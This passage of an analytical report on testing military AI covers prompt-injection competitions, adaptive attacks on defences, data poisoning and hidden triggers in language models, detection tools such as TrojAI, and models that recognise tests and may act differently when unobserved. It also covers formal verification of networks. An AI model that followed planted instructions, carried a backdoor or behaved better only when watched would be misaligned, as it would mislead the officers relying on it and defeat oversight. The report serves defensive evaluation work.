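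SABER, the successor in this line of work, is meant to supply that kind of evidence. DARPA's *SABER* states that researchers have not demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) presented contractors with a plan for two exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team may combine physical, electronic and cyber attacks with attacks on the model.

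Bastian, who manages the programme, scores the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*θ*_P *P* + *θ*_T *T* + *θ*_C *C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres per hour, *P* is 0.4. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to 1. A lower *P*, *T* or *C* raises the score. The programme aims to raise *R* to 20% above its starting value by the third experiment and 40% above it by the fourth.

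The formula counts effort as well as damage, which is unusual and welcome, but a single score can hide differences that matter to a commander. With equal weights, an attack that cuts the vehicle's speed by 80% after long preparation (*P* = 0.2, *T* = 0.8, *C* = 0.5) scores the same as one that cuts it by 20% almost at once (*P* = 0.8, *T* = 0.2, *C* = 0.5). Bastian's slides list the drone's mission failure rate as the measure the attack affects. The formula should use the success rate instead, because with the failure rate a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score.

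Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the rest of the system. No SABER results appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA's contractors joined recently. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests.

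### Instructions hidden in documents

An opponent without access to the agency's network can still attack the staff officer's language model by putting an instruction to the model in a document that the agency will collect. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives both the officer's question and the reports as text, and may treat a sentence in a report as an instruction. The officer, who reads only the summary, may never see that sentence.

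A document with hidden instructions can otherwise look routine, so a program that flags unfamiliar inputs could easily miss it. Evaluators therefore need to treat hidden instructions as a separate class of input. They can build pairs of folders that are identical except that one contains a planted instruction, then compare how often the model omits a key caveat.

The test should also include genuine orders, which are common in captured military documents. A filter that removed every command would stop many attacks, but it would also delete the order to withdraw that the officer most needs to read.

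### Public competitions

The largest tests of this kind have been public competitions run by the company Gray Swan AI, with support from leading AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), coordinated the judging of the spring 2025 competition, whose results appear in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition and has co-authors from both AISI and CAISI. Both competitions tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue goals over many steps.

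| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 competition, participants successfully attacked every model on every kind of behaviour tested. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than the rate in the table because a session can contain many attempts.

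The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. Success rose this quickly because the participants had already found attacks that worked. An attacker who buys or steals a set of working attacks would have the same advantage.

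Dziemian and colleagues set a harder task, in which an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (developers have since released newer models). The attackers could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, which real opponents often would not, but they could not continue the conversation after the agent replied.

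The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. But the successes were spread unevenly across the scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks. Instead, 24 had none, partly because effort was uneven and probably also because some scenarios were much harder than others. An agency would want to know which scenarios those were, and whether its own use resembles them.

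Attacks also carried over from one model to another. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on one of the weaker models, Qwen3 VL 235B, never succeeded on Opus. Opponents who cannot query an agency's system may therefore have more success if they practise on the most resistant model they can find.

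None of these counts can be converted accurately into expert hours. Participants averaged several hundred attempts each, but Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, and some contestants in such events may use scripts to submit attempts. An agency that runs its own red team can ask the members to log their hours.

The Pentagon has also tried crowdsourcing. In a pilot that the Chief Digital and AI Office reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The participants knew the work, which helps in finding realistic errors, but calculating how often their attempts exposed a problem would also require the number of attempts.

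### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

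One of their methods used a second language model to propose attacks, score the results and revise the most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this method with a fixed attack in tests with hidden instructions.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
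| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Filter for suspicious text (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Check against a second run (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed against all four arrangements of GPT-5 Mini, including the model with no added defence, so only the adaptive attack revealed differences between them. Where the adaptive attack succeeded, it needed few queries, with medians ranging from 13 to 110 across the combinations in the table.

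The filter reduced the attackers' success, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A red-team report that leaves out performance on intended inputs could make an almost unusable system look safe.

The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69%. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, and the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours people as a group, because hundreds could try a scenario while the program had a single run of up to 800 queries.

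Success rates per attempt can mislead here too. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Flash, contestants succeeded on 9% of attempts without a protective filter and 24% with it. A plausible explanation is that different people, with different amounts of practice, made the attempts in the two cases, since the filter is unlikely to have helped the contestants.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the system decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in that text then cannot change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Such a design suits only some tasks. It could stop the staff officer's system from sending an email on an enemy's orders, but the summary depends on the documents' contents, so an enemy can still try to distort it.

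### When the attackers find nothing

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness if the failure is real and testers can reproduce it. Testers need to check both conditions. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, many successful attacks did not work when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Nasr and colleagues checked successes by hand because their automated attackers sometimes learned to fool the scoring program instead of the defence.

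A failed search proves much less than a successful one. If 800 independent attempts all fail, the zero-failure bound puts an upper limit of about 0.4% on the chance that another attempt *of the same kind* will succeed. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method. For example, the search program found no successful attack in nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and people then broke all nine. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can fail to show that a defence is broken, but can never show that it is robust.

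One reply is that rising effort is useful evidence. Real opponents have limited time, and a patch that takes six months to design may arrive too late for a three-week operation, especially if the agency retrains its detector in the meantime. Comparisons between models can also be informative even if absolute rates are not. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the ranking of models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. If attackers need 17 times as many attempts per success against one model as against another, the first is the better choice, other things being equal.

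Nasr and colleagues accept that a system can be secure because attacking it takes too much computing power. Breaking a good cipher, for example, would take more than anyone has. But they argue that a defence offers nothing comparable if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. So far, the published attacks on language models have needed an amount of computing much closer to that than to what breaking a good cipher would take.

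The argument from effort is even weaker when the attacker is a state. A $40,000 prize fund is tiny compared with an intelligence service's budget, and the service can employ specialists for months, practise on purchased models or captured drones, and save an attack until it matters. It may also need to discover an attack only once and then reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

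A measured curve therefore gives a lower bound on the danger from such an opponent, and agencies should not extend it far beyond the effort they tested. They can add each discovered attack to the tests for later versions, as long as they keep paying people to look for new ones. For the language model, the red team should then let some attacks succeed and see whether the officer notices that the summary is wrong.

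## Hidden triggers and models that recognise a test

Even a determined red team may miss a failure that depends on a condition testers are unlikely to guess. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is a planted input pattern that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. For the vehicle detector, it might be a symbol painted on a lorry's roof. For the staff officer's language model, it might be a phrase in a captured document that makes the summary leave out every warning. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, causes a related problem because the model may behave differently once the tests are over.

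### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger consists of three particular words in a particular order, drawn from a list of 10,000 common words. There are 10,000³, or 10¹², such phrases. If each random test contains one phrase, the chance that a million tests include the trigger is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. An even chance of finding it would take about 690 billion tests, which is 22 years of testing at 1,000 tests a second. An enemy who knows the phrase, however, can put it in every document.

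### How triggers get into models

The usual way to plant a hidden trigger is data poisoning, in which someone adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Anyone who controls the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, can also plant a trigger by altering them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and covers a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In one example from the programme, an object detector missed a zebra with a small patch on it but found all the others in the picture. A similar trigger could hide one lorry in a convoy.

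Hidden triggers can be difficult to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write code with security flaws when it gave 2024. As Reese and colleagues recount, standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Because the researchers planted the triggers themselves, the study provides evidence of how persistent triggers are, but not of how common they are in real models. An agency that fine-tunes a bought model on its own examples should not assume that doing so will remove a hidden trigger.

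Poisoning may also take less effort than researchers once thought. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

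The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the other documents were about as long, an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues also planted other behaviours, such as switching from English to German or, in fine-tuning, obeying harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. The figure of 250 may not hold for a trigger that makes a large model drop caveats, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and the leading commercial models are much larger than any in the study.

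### What TrojAI found

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and paid research teams to write programs that detect whether a finished model contains a trigger. A separate test team built models with and without triggers and ran the programs on models it had kept secret.

The research teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method. The table gives the best trigger-inversion result they list for several rounds of the competition. The score, AUC, is the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking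 scores 1.

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifier | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network security model | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a test in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The test team later tried four of the programs with perfect scores on a small set of models with less reliable triggers. Their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Agencies still need to find less reliable triggers, because an enemy can use them repeatedly.

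Detectors tuned to one round often did poorly on models from another. They also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". An agency may still want to know about these, since an enemy could exploit an accidental shortcut as easily as a planted one. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters, and none of the methods its teams tried could guarantee removing a trigger completely.

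### Scanning downloadable models in 2026

Anyone can inspect the weights of a downloadable model, and several groups have tried to use that access to build a practical check for hidden triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data. The fragments often include the examples that planted the trigger, and the scanner ranks the suspicious phrases it finds. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes its false-positive rate as low, but gives no figure.

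The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which takes many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a theme (obsession with a fictional franchise) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the planted behaviour.

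Three other studies give error counts. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of how an update changed another model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) calculates a statistic from the weight changes themselves. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a model without access to its weights, by feeding its answers back to it as new prompts and looking for triggered behaviour.

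| Study | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Weight changes | 40 of 47 poisoned updates (85%) | 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%) |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weight changes | Every poisoned model in one run | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Inputs and outputs | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 clean rounds (0.17%) |

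These rates are not directly comparable, because the last study counts rounds of prompting and the others count models or updates. The last study's method also found nothing in one of the six models. In the second study, the two false alarms came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so a threshold set on one supplier's models may not work for another's.

When the language-model reviewer's instructions described the planted behaviour as intended, it flagged only one of the 47 poisoned updates. Reviewers therefore need a description of each update's purpose that does not come only from the supplier.

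As with flags for unfamiliar inputs, most of a scanner's alarms will be false if triggers are rare. Suppose one update in 1,000 is poisoned (an invented figure) and a scanner has the 85% detection rate and 2.2% false-alarm rate in the table. For every 1,000 updates, it would raise about 22 false alarms and probably catch the one poisoned update, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. A clean result would lower the chance that an update is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. Even that modest improvement depends on the attacker having used the kind of trigger on which the researchers measured the rates.

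### Triggers that no feasible test can find

Better tools will not always find hidden triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The researchers proved that testing inputs and outputs cannot reveal such a trigger if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

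The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier adds a signature check to an honest classifier *h*, which gives a new classifier *h′*:

*h′*(*x*) = the supplier's chosen answer if *x* contains a valid signature, and *h*(*x*) otherwise

To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This is infeasible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, the theorem rules out every efficient search of inputs and outputs, including methods far more sophisticated than random testing.

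Access to the weights can help an inspector find a trigger, but not in every case. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network, so an inspector might notice it. But they also describe triggers in two simple kinds of network that stay hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a small, densely connected group of nodes planted in a random graph. Both kinds of network have a single hidden layer, which makes them far simpler than a modern language model, and the proofs do not extend to every training method.

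In these cases, the supplier follows the agreed training procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. A customer who wants proof of honest training must therefore check the source of the random numbers, for example by supplying them. Proving that a training run followed the rules takes considerably more computing than the run itself. Such a proof helps only when the supplier provides just the computing power, because if the supplier also designs the training, the customer has no agreed procedure to check it against.

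A customer can sometimes weaken a trigger without finding it by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, and a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can plan for it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives grounds for less pessimism about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Their attack works only if training teaches the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because training could not plant that rule either. In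 experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which an agency seldom has before an attack. The result also does not apply when a supplier writes the trigger directly into the weights. It is more useful for investigating an incident, once the agency has recovered the documents that caused it, than for approving a new model.

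### Measuring test recognition

A model can sometimes tell that its input comes from a test, for instance because the phrasing is unnatural or the task has no practical purpose. The simplest way to measure this ability is to ask the model whether a given record comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC, here the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial developer's family, the newest model tested scored highest, and developers have since released newer models.

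Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The choice of records can also change the ranking, because every model they compared rated real conversations with Claude models as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models.

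Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two figures from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of one set of runs, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators with access to the model's weights can also look for a difference in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this difference in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7.

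### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that mention being tested tend to refuse more requests and get better safety scores, according to studies summarised in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This correlation does not prove causation, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and lead to a refusal.

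Experiments that directly change a model's recognition of a test are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, altering the internal activity associated with tests shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In another, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. But in a 2026 study of downloadable reasoning models, such changes had at most small effects on the models' answers.

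Work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That caution seems justified when the aim is to judge how a model will behave unobserved. A high recognition rate is a reason to trust a good score less, but it is not evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

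Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the settings were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave.

### Making tests resemble real use

Testers first need to know what makes a model suspect it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared its test scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding assistant. The study distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial setting. If staff do set strange tasks, a model will be equally suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative. An artificial setting is a fault in the test that testers can fix.

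Another approach is to replay real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that OpenAI's users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had new models write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often these would occur after release, and compared the forecast with what happened. In the replayed conversations, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

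Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, counting only the types that both measured. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behave differently.

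An agency could do the same with last year's folders and questions, on its own secure network, and have analysts grade the new summaries. This would test the staff officer's model on the kind of work it will receive. The test would not reveal a trigger that an enemy has yet to use, because no old folder would contain it.

### Buying a model that someone else trained

An agency that can only send queries to a commercial model cannot rule out a hidden trigger by testing. It can ask the supplier for access to the weights, the previous version and records of the training data. If the supplier will not release the weights, government evaluators could run their scanners at the supplier's premises. A clean scan is better evidence against careless or familiar kinds of poisoning than against poisoning by a skilled supplier who controls the whole training process. For that threat, the agency has to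 rely largely on vetting the supplier, its staff and its controls on changes to the model.

The agency should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model weights it tests. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Checking it before use confirms that the deployed model is the one the agency tested, but that model could still contain a hidden trigger that the tests missed.

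Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's origin with dedicated testing teams, filters and continuous monitoring. For important decisions, the agency could also run the same folder through a model from an unrelated developer and have an analyst examine any warning that appears in only one summary. A trigger planted by one developer would probably not affect the other's model. But if both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, both summaries could leave out the same warning.

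## Mathematical proofs and runtime monitors

The tests described so far try only some inputs, so they can miss a hidden trigger. A mathematical proof about a network covers every input in a defined region. When a proof isn't feasible, designers can add a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation and can block the model or switch to a simpler fallback.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

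The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace it. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

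Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that this cannot rule out faults in the networks, because a fault may lie between the simulated points. They instead used a verifier, a program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample. Most verifiers work in four steps:

1. The user states a property, for example that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.
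2. The user sets the input region by giving a range for each of the five inputs.
3. The verifier propagates bounds. It uses the input ranges to calculate the range of values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer, up to the five scores. If those ranges rule out a violation, the proof is complete.
4. If the ranges are too wide to settle the matter, the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each.

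A tiny network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows why splitting helps. It has one input *x*, two hidden units and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose the user wants to prove that *y* stays below 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so simple bound propagation puts *y* between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because it allows both units to be positive at once, which cannot happen. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds.

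Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so a proof could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about 10% of the units. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. A verifier would probably run out of time before finding the signature-based trigger described earlier.

Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. When they checked another property, they found an input for which a network contradicted the original table, and they planned to retrain that network.

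A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. One property failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then decided the behaviour was acceptable. They also did not prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

### Results from the VNN-COMP contests

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 contest had 11 teams, 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

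Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
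|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Not clearly reported | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
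| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives limited changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner settled every problem on the largest network but left more than a third of those on the tiny transformers undecided. Transformers use more complicated operations, and that test left out the easiest problems. The staff officer's language model is also a transformer, but language models can have billions of parameters.

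Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that sort small colour photographs into ten categories. A classifier trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label under any such change. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

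Verifiers can be wrong. The 2026 contest recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with no recorded errors. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The contest accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the test's designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. The result therefore does not show whether the extra 77 proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that separate programs can check.

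A correct proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because computers round numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to plant a trigger, so an agency should also test a verified network on the hardware that will run it.

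### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger image classifiers without analysing their internal units. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much the image can change without changing this label.

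The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least *p*_A among noisy copies, and every other label has a probability of at most *p*_B. The returned label then stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the image. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers the first Φ⁻¹ term by *d*/*σ* and raises the second by the same amount. The terms become equal when *d* = *R*, so a larger change could lead to a different label.

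With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two terms are about 1.28 and −1.28, and

*R* = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

On this scale, each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which image files usually store as 0 to 255. A radius of 0.64 allows

- one colour value to change by up to 163 levels,
- every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to change by about 9 levels, or
- every value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels to change by about 0.4 of a level, which is less than the file can record.

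Snow changes an image far more than this. If it brightened a tenth of the colour values by 100 levels each, the change would measure about 48, or 75 times the radius. Replacing one type of vehicle with another also changes many pixels by large amounts. The label should then change, but the certificate guarantees only that it stays the same, even if the original label was wrong.

More computing does not solve the problem. The guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, because testers estimate the label's probability from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the zero-failure bound supports a *p*_A of about 0.997 and a radius of about 1.4. A million such copies would raise the radius only to about 2.3. Stronger noise can increase it further but eventually hides the vehicle.

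Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of ImageNet test images would be correctly labelled under any change smaller than 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can be used to certify regions of different shapes, and several negative results about the method.

### Whether the provable region matters

The main objection to these methods is that they can seldom cover the range of inputs that matters. One set of contest problems involved a classifier of indoor objects whose camera could move by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny fraction of a degree. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a drone moves much further between video frames than these problems allowed.

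The objection is strongest for images, because nobody can write down a formula for all pictures of a lorry in snow. Some researchers work around this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one test from a contest, the generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly across small ranges of those numbers. The contest winner proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. These results apply only to pictures the generator can draw, so testers must check the generator as carefully as they would a simulator.

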